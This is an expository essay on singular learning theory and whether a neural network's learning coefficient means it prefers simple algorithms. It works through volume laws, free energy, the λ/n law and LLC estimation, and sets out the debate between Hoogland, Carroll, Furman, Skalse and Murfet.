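# Does singular learning theory show that neural networks prefer simple algorithms?

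## Background: degenerate solutions and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian learning for statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, has developed it with students and collaborators over more than two decades. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) includes neural networks among these models, along with mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorisations. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures how freely the parameters can move around a good solution before the error rises.

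Some researchers, several of whom work on AI alignment, argue that this mathematics explains why trained neural networks generalise. A large network could fit its training data in countless ways, most of them useless on new data, yet training usually reaches a solution that also works on new data. These researchers argue that the solutions that generalise are simple, that simple solutions have more nearby parameter settings that fit the data almost as well, and that learning therefore favours them.

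### The puzzle of random labels

The modern form of the problem dates from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016), which reported an experiment on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers replaced the training labels with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers with the same settings as before. A small version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights fitted 100% of the training labels, whether they were real or random. It classified 85.75% of new images correctly after training on real labels and 9.78%, about chance level for ten classes, after training on random ones. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

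This was a problem for classical statistical learning theory, which is a different subject from singular learning theory despite the similar name. The classical theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by the capacity of the model class, which is roughly how well it can fit arbitrary data. A class that can memorise a million random labels has so much capacity that the bound is too loose to rule out any test error. Regularisers, which engineers add to limit complexity, did not explain the generalisation either. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together raised Inception's test accuracy on real labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its ability to generalise did not depend on them.

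Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), three philosophers who review the debate in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, write that the puzzle still stands ten years later. They argue that the classical bounds cannot help. If the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new cases, then a network with no training errors has a gap of at least q between training and test error, however much data it is trained on. Most newer explanations rely on an inductive bias towards simplicity, where an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one function over another when both fit the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these explanations concern the simplicity of a single trained model and lack a theorem tying it to good generalisation, which the classical theory had for the simplicity of a whole model class.

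Singular learning theory is interesting partly because it includes a theorem that relates the learning coefficient to test error, at least for a Bayesian learner. Most of the controversy is about a separate question, whether this coefficient should be called a measure of simplicity.

### Regular and singular models

A neural network with d weights has a parameter vector w, a list of d numbers. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of w the input-output function that the network computes with those weights. Many settings can give the same function. For example, in a network with two weights that computes f(x) = a·b·x, the settings (2, 3), (6, 1) and (1, 6) all give 6x. Real networks have the same property on a large scale. Doubling the weights that feed a ReLU unit (a unit that passes on positive input and outputs zero otherwise) and halving the weights that leave it doesn't change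 the network's output. If the weights that leave a unit are all zero, the weights that feed it can take any value without changing the output.

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameter settings, and updates it on n training examples. The result is the posterior, which is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w)),

where Lₙ(w) is the average training loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network with weights w gives to the correct output, averaged over the examples. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A prior over weights also yields a prior over functions, P(f), the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute the function f. A rival explanation of generalisation starts from P(f), which its proponents estimate by sampling networks at random.

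The theory measures error against the truth and not against the training sample. Let q be the true distribution of the data and p(·|w) the distribution that the network with weights w predicts. The error K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x|w) ] dx.

K(w) is the average number of nats per example lost by predicting with w instead of the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the prediction is exact. The expected loss on new data, L(w), equals K(w) plus the entropy of the true distribution, which is the part of the loss due to irreducible noise. When the outputs are real numbers with unit Gaussian noise, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's function and the true one. For the two-weight network, with inputs of unit variance and a true function that is zero everywhere, this gives K = ½a²b².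 The perfect solutions are therefore the two axes of the (a, b) plane, which cross at the origin.

Classical statistics assumes that models are not degenerate in this way. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023; published at AISTATS 2025) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, which means that any small change in the parameters changes the predictions to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular. Linear regression on independent inputs is regular. The two-weight network fails both conditions, because (2, 3) and (6, 1) give the same distribution and because a small step from the origin in either weight alone does not change the predictions.

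The textbook formulas fail in the singular case because of the shape of the error surface. Around the best parameter of a regular model, K curves upward in every direction like a bowl, and with enough data the posterior becomes a Gaussian at the bottom. The formulas depend on that Gaussian. At the origin of the two-weight example, every second derivative of K is zero, so there is no bowl and no Gaussian. The number of curved directions can't serve as the true dimension either, because it is zero at the origin even though a diagonal step away from the origin increases the error.

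Degeneracy is the freedom to move the parameters near a solution with little or no change in the loss. Some degeneracy, such as that from rescaling ReLU units, is the same at every solution. The argument depends on the degeneracy that differs between solutions.

### The volume law

To compare the room around different solutions, fix a tolerance ε and ask what share of the prior probability lies on parameters whose error is below ε. Call this share V(ε). As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and the speed of the shrinkage is what counts. In the form Watanabe gives it, the law for small ε is

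V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which adds a logarithmic correction, and c is a constant. A lower λ means the volume of good parameters shrinks more slowly, so the solution is more degenerate.

We can see how the exponent arises with a single weight w, which has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If K = w², the error is below ε when |w| < √ε, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If K = w⁶, the error is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/6), so λ = 1/6. Both functions have a single minimum at zero, but w⁶ is much flatter near it. When ε is one in a million, the error is below ε on 0.1% of the interval for w² and 10% for w⁶.

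With two weights, a solution can be degenerate in more ways. The table gives λ and m for six error functions, and the share of the interval or square from −1 to 1 on which the error is below one millionth.

| Error K near the solution | λ | m | Share with K below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| w⁶ | 1/6 | 1 | 10% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.00008% |
| w₁², with w₂ free | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1% |
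| w₁²·w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.8% |
| w₁²·w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 6.2% |

The sum of two squares is the regular case, where both weights matter and λ is half their number. If one weight is idle, λ drops to 1/2, as if the model had only one parameter. The product w₁²·w₂² has the same λ as the idle-weight case but about eight times the volume, because two lines of solutions cross at the origin. The multiplicity accounts for this difference. In the last row, λ does not correspond to a whole number of parameters.

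Lau and colleagues interpret λ in terms of information. Specifying a region that occupies a share V of the parameter space takes −log₂ V bits. Halving the error tolerance multiplies the region's volume by about 2^(−λ), so the learning coefficient is about the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Each halving takes half a bit for K = w², a sixth of a bit for K = w⁶, and 500 bits for a regular model with a thousand parameters.

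Real error surfaces are rarely products of powers. Watanabe's main technical step was to use Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities, by which a suitable change of coordinates turns any analytic error function into such a product locally. In the new coordinates u₁, …, u_d the error is u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), and the change of variables multiplies the volume element by u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d) and a positive factor. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates, and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for it at one place. Polar coordinates illustrate the rule in the regular case. The bowl w₁² + w₂² becomes r², and the area element becomes r dr dθ, so k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = 2/2 = 1, as in the table. In d dimensions the volume element contains the factor r^(d−1), and the same rule gives λ = d/2.

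For regular models, λ = d/2 and m = 1. At degenerate solutions, λ is smaller than d/2, provided that the prior gives those solutions positive density. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics that is derived from the Fisher information, is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that λ is at least d/2 under this prior. The advantage of degenerate solutions therefore depends partly on the prior. The learning coefficient also depends on the true distribution, so the same architecture can have different coefficients on different tasks.

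### Free energy and the price of complexity

Volume matters to a Bayesian learner because the posterior spreads over regions of parameters. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives the data when it averages over that region:

F = −log ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) dw.

The difference between the free energies of two regions is the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior probabilities, so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

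The volume law gives an approximate value for the integral. Take out the factor exp(−nL) for the loss at the best point of the region. What remains is roughly the average of exp(−n·K(w)) under the prior. This weight is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is many times larger, so the average is about equal to V(1/n), the share of parameters with error below 1/n. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives

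F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant.

The shortcut is close in both one-weight examples. For a million training examples, the exact average of exp(−n·w²) over the interval is 0.00089, while V(1/n) is 0.001. For w⁶, the exact average is 0.093 and V(1/n) is 0.1. The full theorem must also account for the randomness of the training sample. Watanabe shows that, after the change of coordinates, this randomness affects the formula only through the training loss and the constant-order term.

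In a regular model the same formula reads F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n, which is the Bayesian information criterion that statisticians have long used to choose between models. The first term measures misfit, and the second is a penalty for every parameter. For the Inception network above, with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images, log n is about 10.8 and the penalty is about 8.9 million nats. Guessing blindly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats per image, or 115,000 nats in all, so the criterion absurdly ranks guessing above the trained network. If the penalty is λ log n instead, a network with perfect fit does better than guessing as long as λ is below about 10,600, which is 1.3% of d/2. This threshold is rough, since it leaves out the constant and applies a large-sample formula to a network with far more weights than images. Still, it indicates how much smaller than the parameter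 count the network's effective complexity must be for the Bayesian formula to rank it above guessing.

A region's share of the posterior falls with both its misfit and its complexity, so the most accurate solution need not hold most of the posterior. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, describes the simplest case. Near one minimum, the error is a sum of ten squares, so λ = 5. Near another, with slightly higher loss, it is a sum of eight squares and two parameters are free, so λ = 4. Which minimum holds more of the posterior depends on the amount of data.

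Larger numbers make the effect plain. Let region A have a loss 0.01 nats per example lower than region B, and let its learning coefficient be higher by 10. Ignoring constants and taking m = 1 for both, the free energy of A minus that of B is

10 ln n − 0.01 n.

When this is positive, B, the simpler and slightly worse solution, has more of the posterior. At n = 1,000 the complexity term is 69 nats and the accuracy term is 10, so the difference is 59 nats, or odds of more than 10²⁵ to 1 for B. The two terms are equal at n ≈ 9,100. The odds are about 3 to 1 for B at 9,000 examples and about 2,700 to 1 for A at 10,000. They go from 10 to 1 for B to 10 to 1 for A within about 500 examples, because each new example near the crossing shifts the balance by almost 0.009 nats. The complexity term grows logarithmically with n and the accuracy term grows linearly, so the less accurate solution can have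 more of the posterior over a wide range of n, but the more accurate one eventually overtakes it.

People in the field call switches of this kind phase transitions of the posterior. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, a tutorial, concludes more generally that at finite n a region of imperfect solutions can dominate if its λ is low enough. However, the arithmetic leaves out the constant terms, and critics object that these may matter more than the logarithmic term at realistic sample sizes. Murfet acknowledged in the interview with Filan that the lower-order terms of the expansion are unknown, so a switch implied by the leading terms may not occur in a real system.

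### The λ/n law

The same coefficient governs test error. Suppose the learner predicts each new example by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. The expected loss on example n + 1 is exactly the expected increase in free energy from n examples to n + 1. The misfit term contributes the unavoidable loss L. The penalty contributes λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), the paper by Susan Wei and colleagues that brought the theory to many deep learning researchers, derives the law in this way:

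expected Bayes generalisation error ≈ λ/n.

At a thousand examples, a regular model with ten parameters has an expected excess loss of 0.005 nats, while a singular model with ten parameters and λ = 2 has 0.002. Purely verbal appeals to simplicity lack a theorem like this one, in which the number of parameters matters only through λ. A network with millions of weights can therefore in principle generalise well from modest data if its learning coefficient on the task is small.

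This result covers less than its admirers sometimes suggest, because it concerns the average over the whole posterior, whereas engineers train a single network. Degeneracy can increase the excess loss if the learner picks the single best-fitting parameter. Watanabe shows that, under some technical conditions, the excess loss is then 1/(2n) times the largest squared value that a random function, generated by the noise in the sample, reaches on the set of optimal parameters. A larger set gives this function more places to reach a high value. Watanabe offers this as a reason why Bayesian inference does better than maximum likelihood in singular models. The theory gives no guarantees for training procedures other than Bayesian inference. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), which studies one such procedure, begins by remarking that there is little reason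 in advance to expect a preference for singular solutions.

The theorems also require that the examples be independent draws from one distribution, that the parameter space be bounded, and that the loss be an analytic function of the weights, which smooth activation functions satisfy and ReLU units in general do not. A further condition, relatively finite variance, is that the log-ratio between the best model's predictions and those of another parameter setting w does not fluctuate too much compared with the error of w. This holds automatically when some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is reasonable to assume for real data, and where it fails the free energy can behave differently. *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, which opens the tutorial series that includes the Occam's razor piece, fairly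 distinguishes the core theorems, which have rigorous proofs, from their implications for modern deep learning, which it calls "still speculative".

### Estimating the coefficient around one solution

The learning coefficient of a whole model is the smallest exponent among all its best solutions. A trained network sits at one particular solution w*, and the useful quantity there is the local learning coefficient, or LLC: the same exponent, with the volume counted only in a small ball around w*. Lau and colleagues defined it and showed how to estimate it. Since nobody can compute the volume of a region in a million dimensions directly, they let a random walk explore the neighbourhood of w* and record how much the loss goes up. The walk samples from a distribution proportional to

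exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ),

where β = 1/log n flattens the landscape and γ sets the strength of a spring that holds the walk near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of Lₙ(w) along the walk − Lₙ(w*) ).

If small random displacements barely raise the loss, the estimate is low. By the volume law with m = 1, the amount of parameter space at error level t scales like t^(λ−1), and the walk weights that level by exp(−nβt). The mean of t under the product of the two is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ leaves λ, so the formula returns the exponent itself. The choice of β comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which proved that the average of nLₙ at this setting has the same leading terms as the free energy, even for singular models.

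The random walk is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is ordinary gradient descent on small batches of data with Gaussian noise added at each step. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for λ in these networks, the most realistic ones for which such a formula exists. Across randomly built networks of up to 100 million parameters, the estimates followed the theoretical values closely. No comparable check exists for networks with nonlinear units at that scale. For an image classifier such as ResNet18, the team compares estimates only with one another, under the same sampler settings.

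The estimate depends heavily on the settings. If the step size is too small, the walk does not reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the walk becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or meaningless. If the walk moves into a region of lower loss than w*, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. A spring that is too strong hides the local geometry altogether. The claim that the version with the spring has exactly the coefficient defined by the volume law is still a conjecture, supported so far by experiments.

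Later studies have met these problems in small networks. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Zhongtian Chen and colleagues had to choose the step size by hand for each group of solutions. They consider the estimates sound for ranking solutions by degeneracy but say the exact values are hard to obtain. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 157 ± 57 for a whole small network, using sampler settings that did not transfer, compared with 147 ± 2 for one block of such a network. For a single inactive unit, the sampler returned a negative value under every setting tried, although theory suggests a small positive one.

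## The argument from degeneracy to simplicity, premise by premise

People who say that neural networks prefer simple solutions use "simple" for three different properties. The first is that a solution has few effective parameters, which means a low learning coefficient. This coefficient describes one region of parameter space, for a given architecture and data distribution. The second is that the function has a short description, whatever machine computes it. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function on a fixed universal computer. The third is that the network's algorithm, the steps by which it gets from input to output, is compact.

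Addition modulo 113 shows why we need to distinguish functions from algorithms. The task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 50 make 37. There are 113² = 12,769 questions. A network could store the answer to each one, and a table of those answers takes about 87,000 bits to write out. Small transformers trained on this task can also learn a trigonometric method. Zach Furman, who worked with Lau on the LLC estimator, describes it in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026).

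The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole-number frequencies k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. The middle layers combine the values for a and b through identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The output layer scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies. At the correct answer every cosine equals 1, while at a wrong answer the cosines differ and partly cancel. A single frequency can separate the candidates badly. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct 37. With k = 40 it scores −0.61, so adding the scores from both frequencies separates 38 clearly from 37.

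The stored table and the trigonometric method compute the same function on all 12,769 questions, so they share one Kolmogorov complexity, which is small because "add and take the remainder" is a short program. A measure defined on functions therefore cannot distinguish a network that contains 12,769 separate facts from one that contains a single procedure. Furman concludes that a network's program must depend on its parameters and not only on the function they compute. In practice, the two kinds of solution usually compute different functions too. Researchers studying this task trained the network on only part of the table, perhaps 30%, or about 3,800 pairs. Early in training, the network had memorised those pairs and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, it switched to the trigonometric method and answered nearly all the remaining questions correctly. This delayed jump is known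 as grokking.

### Four premises

The argument from degeneracy to simplicity got its popular form in January 2023, in Jesse Hoogland's post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. Hoogland put the central claim in terms of singularities, the points where the set of minimum-loss parameters crosses itself or comes to a sharp corner. The post equates being near a more complex singularity with having fewer parameters, a simpler function and better generalisation. The vocabulary can be confusing, because the geometry is "complex" exactly where the learning coefficient is low.

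Liam Carroll's tutorial *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* followed in June. It also links low λ and low generalisation error with a double arrow, and it presents the free energy formula as a rigorous version of Occam's razor. Furman's essay of January 2026 makes a more ambitious claim about what the simplicity consists of. It proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs, built from small reusable parts, that explain the data. Furman offers degeneracy as a possible clue to how this works, since more degenerate solutions take up more of parameter space, which amounts to an implicit prior in their favour. Furman calls all this a hypothesis. The published summary of Hoogland's September 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, is bolder and says that the theory explains why neural networks generalise, through degeneracy in the loss landscape.

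Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Training a network by gradient descent gives roughly the same results as Bayesian updating.
2. With realistic amounts of data, the posterior favours solutions with a low learning coefficient over others that fit about equally well.
3. In a neural network, a low learning coefficient means a simple algorithm.
4. Simple algorithms generalise on the tasks that people train networks on.

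In their expository posts, Hoogland and Carroll both acknowledge that the first premise is weak. Hoogland called the relation between Bayesian inference and gradient descent the "overall biggest source of doubt", and Carroll described it as a key open problem. Hoogland was less worried about the amount of data, remarking that a few trillion tokens are much closer to infinity than to zero. But the terms that the asymptotic formula omits can grow with the network, so a large amount of data does not guarantee that the formula is accurate.

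The fourth premise is about the world, and random labels show what happens when it fails. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write down, and hardly any such list has a much shorter program, so a network that fits the list has no compact algorithm to find. Furman uses this to explain why the same network generalises from real labels and not from random ones. Some theory supports the step from short programs to good predictions. Ray Solomonoff's method of induction, from the 1960s, considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Over any sequence of data, its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the length of that predictor's program. If a 10,000-bit program predicts well, the method's total loss is at most about 6,900 nats higher, or 0.007 nats per example over a million examples.

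This does not guarantee that a short program for recognising dogs exists. Joar Skalse, whose *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) is the best-known critique of the argument, believes that networks do favour simple functions and that real problems mostly have simple answers. In the discussion under the post, Skalse adds that the belief about real problems is an assumption about the world that mathematics cannot establish.

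The λ/n law gives the error of a Bayesian learner once the learning coefficient λ is known. It leads from a low λ to a low error without reference to algorithms, but it doesn't replace the last two premises, because it leaves open whether λ is low when a network learns to classify photographs. An explanation for a low λ would be that photographs have a compact classification algorithm, and that a compact algorithm leaves many of the network's weights free to move. This explanation needs the claim that simple algorithms have a low λ, which is the converse of premise 3. Premise 3 itself matters to someone who measures a low λ in a trained network and wants to infer what sort of algorithm the network has learned. Hoogland uses double arrows to assert both claims, but the evidence for them is not equally good.

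### Two questions about generalisation

Skalse's critique describes a polynomial model with redundant parameters that satisfies the theory's assumptions, but in which the more complicated function has the lower learning coefficient. In a comment on the post, Murfet agreed that the learning coefficient and Kolmogorov complexity are different quantities, and divided the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, when the Bayesian information criterion penalises every parameter. The second is why neural networks, out of all the overparameterised models one could build, generalise well on the data people care about.

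Murfet thinks the theory comes close to fully answering the question of possibility. The remaining steps are to justify the large-sample limit, connect the Bayesian error to the test error of a network trained by gradient descent, and check that technical conditions such as relatively finite variance hold in practice. Murfet conceded that the theory's results are far from explaining why neural networks in particular succeed. An explanation would need an ingredient specific to neural networks, and the general theorems apply to every singular model. Murfet added that nobody understands what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

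Murfet did claim one advance on the harder question, which uses a different measure of error from the one behind the λ/n law. Suppose that, instead of averaging the predictions of the whole posterior, one draws a single parameter setting from it and uses that network alone. The expected loss of such a draw is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the loss of the best solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the loss on individual training examples varies across the posterior. In a regular model that can represent the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2, so a single draw has an expected excess loss of d/n, twice that of the averaged prediction. In a singular model both can be much smaller. The formula reduces the question of why networks generalise on natural data to the question of why L₀, λ and ν are small there. Skalse accepted that the reduction is relevant and not trivial,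 but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would get closer to a solution.

Murfet had met people, in Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed that the theory had already explained why neural networks generalise, and he called Skalse's complaint about this fair. For the time being, Murfet saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and the emergence of structure during training. Carroll defended the Occam's razor title by contrasting singular models with linear regression. Linear regression can also represent simple models, by setting its high-order coefficients to zero, but its posterior does not concentrate on those settings unless the data require it. In a singular model, the posterior does concentrate on parameters with fewer effective dimensions. Skalse answered that if a Bayesian learner does obey some version of Occam's razor, the reason must lie in its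 prior and its parameter-function map, and that the theory explains little about either.

Skalse has the stronger argument here. A Bayesian learner with the polynomial model can satisfy the first two premises and still prefer a needlessly complicated solution. So anything special about neural networks has to enter the argument in premise 3.

### Counting the units a function needs

The best case for premise 3 starts with very small networks, whose learning coefficients can be calculated exactly. Take a network with one hidden unit and no biases, f(x) = a·tanh(bx). If the true function is zero, the network matches it whenever a = 0 or b = 0. Near the origin tanh(bx) is about bx, so the error behaves like a²b². This is the crossing-lines example from the background section, so λ = 1/2. If the true function is instead 2·tanh(3x), only the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) compute it, and a small change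 in either weight changes the output to first order, so λ = 2/2 = 1. The zero function, which needs no hidden unit, therefore has half the learning coefficient of 2·tanh(3x), which needs one.

With a second unit, the network is f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x). If the target needs both units, all four weights matter and λ = 2. If it needs only one, the spare unit can be redundant in two ways. It can be dead, with a₂ = 0 and b₂ free, in which case the other three weights matter and the coefficient there is 3/2. Or it can duplicate the first unit, with b₁ = b₂ = b* and the two output weights adding up to the required a*.

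The duplicate is more degenerate. To see why, let b₁ = b* + s and b₂ = b* + t, with s and t small, and expand the output in powers of s and t. To leading order, the error is zero only when three combinations are all zero: a₁ + a₂ − a*, a₁s + a₂t, and a₁s² + a₂t². The first two each add a squared term to the error, and so contribute 1/2 each to λ. Once a₁s + a₂t is zero, s is proportional to t, so the third combination is proportional to t². Its square is proportional to t⁴, which contributes 1/4. The remaining direction, which shifts output weight from one unit to the other, contributes nothing, so λ = 5/4.

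This kind of calculation becomes laborious for larger networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a general formula for upper bounds on λ at solutions with dead or duplicate units, for a wide class of smooth activation functions. For tanh networks with one input, the smaller of the two bounds equals the exact learning coefficient that Aoyagi had found. The table applies the formula to networks with one input and one output.

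| Hidden units | Units the target needs | Weights | Half the weights | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 14.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

In the network with a hundred units, each unit that the target needs adds close to 1 to the learning coefficient, because both of its weights matter in full. Spare units add much less. A hundred of them add 5 in total, and for large networks the total grows only as half the square root of their number. So λ is roughly the number of working units plus a small amount for unused capacity. By the λ/n law, after 10,000 examples this network has an expected excess loss of about 0.0006 nats on a target that needs one unit and 0.01 nats on a target that needs all hundred.

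This is what premise 3 predicts, with one complication. The dead-unit and duplicate-unit solutions compute the same function with different internal arrangements, and the learning coefficient distinguishes them, as a measure of algorithms should. But with one spare unit, the duplicate has the lower coefficient, although most engineers would call the network with the dead unit simpler. At a million examples, the difference of 1/4 makes the duplicate solution's posterior probability about 30 times higher, ignoring constants. With ten or more spare units the order reverses, and the most degenerate arrangement has all the spare units near zero. The learning coefficient is lower when a network is less sensitive to small changes in its weights, which generally, but not always, goes with tidiness.

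### Degeneracies in larger networks

Networks of practical size contain more of the same kinds of slack. Hoogland distinguishes the symmetries that every parameter setting shares, such as exchanging two units, from those that appear only at particular settings. The second kind can differ between solutions, so they can favour one solution over another. For example, a unit may have no effect on the output because a weight is zero, or several nonzero weights may cancel each other.

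A unit in a ReLU layer that has 784 inputs and feeds ten outputs has 795 parameters: 784 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights. If no input in the data distribution switches the unit on, and it stays off when its incoming weights and bias move slightly, then all 795 parameters can vary slightly without changing the network's outputs on the data. This dead unit contributes nothing to the learning coefficient, whereas a working unit can contribute up to 794/2 = 397, because rescaling always leaves it one free direction.

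ReLU units can also become degenerate without switching off. A unit that computes max(0, x + b) has a breakpoint at x = −b, where its output bends. Suppose that all inputs lie between −1 and 1. If b = −0.3, the breakpoint is at 0.3, among the data, and moving it changes the function. If b = 1.5, the breakpoint is at −1.5, outside the data, and the unit is linear over the whole input range. Raising b to 1.6 then adds the same constant to the output for every input, which a change in the output bias can cancel, so the unit's bias no longer counts as an effective parameter.

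These degeneracies are local, meaning that each involves a few units and their connections. This is the best general reason to expect premise 3 to hold, because an algorithm that uses few units and connections leaves the rest free to vary. Storing a table of thousands of facts requires many weights to have particular values, whereas the trigonometric method needs only a few frequencies and can leave the rest of the network idle. Furman makes the related point that dead units make a network's effective size depend on its weights, which is necessary for training to add or remove a subroutine through continuous changes.

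Carroll and Skalse disagree less about premise 3 than the titles of their posts suggest. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll calls the polynomial model pathological and cites an experiment on a small network whose posterior favoured a solution with one working unit over a solution with two. Skalse replies that a low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, and denies only that the theory's mathematics shows this. On Skalse's view, premise 3 is probably true but unproven.

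### Theorems about particular architectures

In that exchange, Murfet could list only three sets of results in the theory specifically about neural networks: Aoyagi's learning coefficients for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's then-forthcoming work on deep linear networks. The list has since grown. Kurumadani covers smooth activation functions such as swish, which many modern networks use. Kurumadani also credits Aoyagi with the coefficient for three-layer ReLU networks, which was one of the aims of Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), and leaves the extension beyond three layers to future work.

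Among deep architectures, deep linear networks have the most complete answer. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so it computes a linear function at any depth. The natural measure of simplicity for a linear function is its rank, the number of independent patterns in the input that affect the output. Aoyagi's formula for the learning coefficient assumes that the true function is linear and that its rank is at most the width of the network's narrowest layer, according to *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024). The next table gives the coefficient for networks in which every layer, including input and output, is 100 units wide.

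| Weight matrices | Parameters | λ, target of rank 0 | λ, target of rank 10 | λ, target of rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3,750 | 3,988 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,750 | 3,178 | 5,000 |

With a single matrix, the model is ordinary linear regression, and the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters whatever the target. With ten matrices, the network has ten times as many parameters and computes the same set of functions, but λ is lower for every target of less than full rank. Intuitively, any one of the ten matrices can remove a pattern in the input, so there are many more ways to remove a pattern than to transmit it. Lau and colleagues evaluated the formula for many random networks with between 2 and 800 hidden layers, and λ fell with depth even as the parameter count rose.

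This is the clearest case of the link between degeneracy and simplicity, since the learning coefficient rises with the rank of the target. The functions and the data are the same in all three rows, so the bias must come from the parameter-function map, which is the only thing that differs. Depth creates a preference for low rank that ordinary regression lacks, so the preference cannot come from Bayesian learning as such. Whether nonlinear networks owe their simplicity to the same mechanism is a separate question, since rank has no obvious counterpart among the functions they compute.

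For deep networks with nonlinear units, the most useful result is a bound that Shuya Nagayasu proved with Watanabe. Since the standard theorems do not cover ReLU networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, bound the free energy directly. They suppose that a small ReLU network generated the data and that the learner trains a larger one, with at least as many layers and with layers at least as wide. If the inputs are bounded, the average free energy satisfies

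F ≤ nS + λ* log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the data, C does not depend on n, and λ* is half the number of parameters in the small network. The size of the larger network does not appear in λ* at all.

Suppose the data come from a network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of five units and one output. This network has 61 parameters, so λ* = 30.5. A learner with ten hidden layers of 100 units has 92,101 parameters, so its coefficient under the classical criterion would be 46,050, about 1,500 times the bound. If the inputs are unbounded and can be negative, the bound includes an extra term for the width of the first hidden layer and rises to 78.

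The proof uses the degeneracies described above. The integrand in the free energy is positive, so integrating over part of the parameter space can only raise the free energy. Nagayasu and Watanabe choose a part where the large network imitates the small one. In the first hidden layer, the spare units have positive incoming weights and negative biases. In every later layer, their biases are negative, and so are the weights that reach them from the working units. This keeps them off, and these weights can vary freely as long as they keep their signs. Each spare layer only adds a positive shift to its input, which the last layer's bias subtracts. Only the small network's 61 parameters remain to be fitted.

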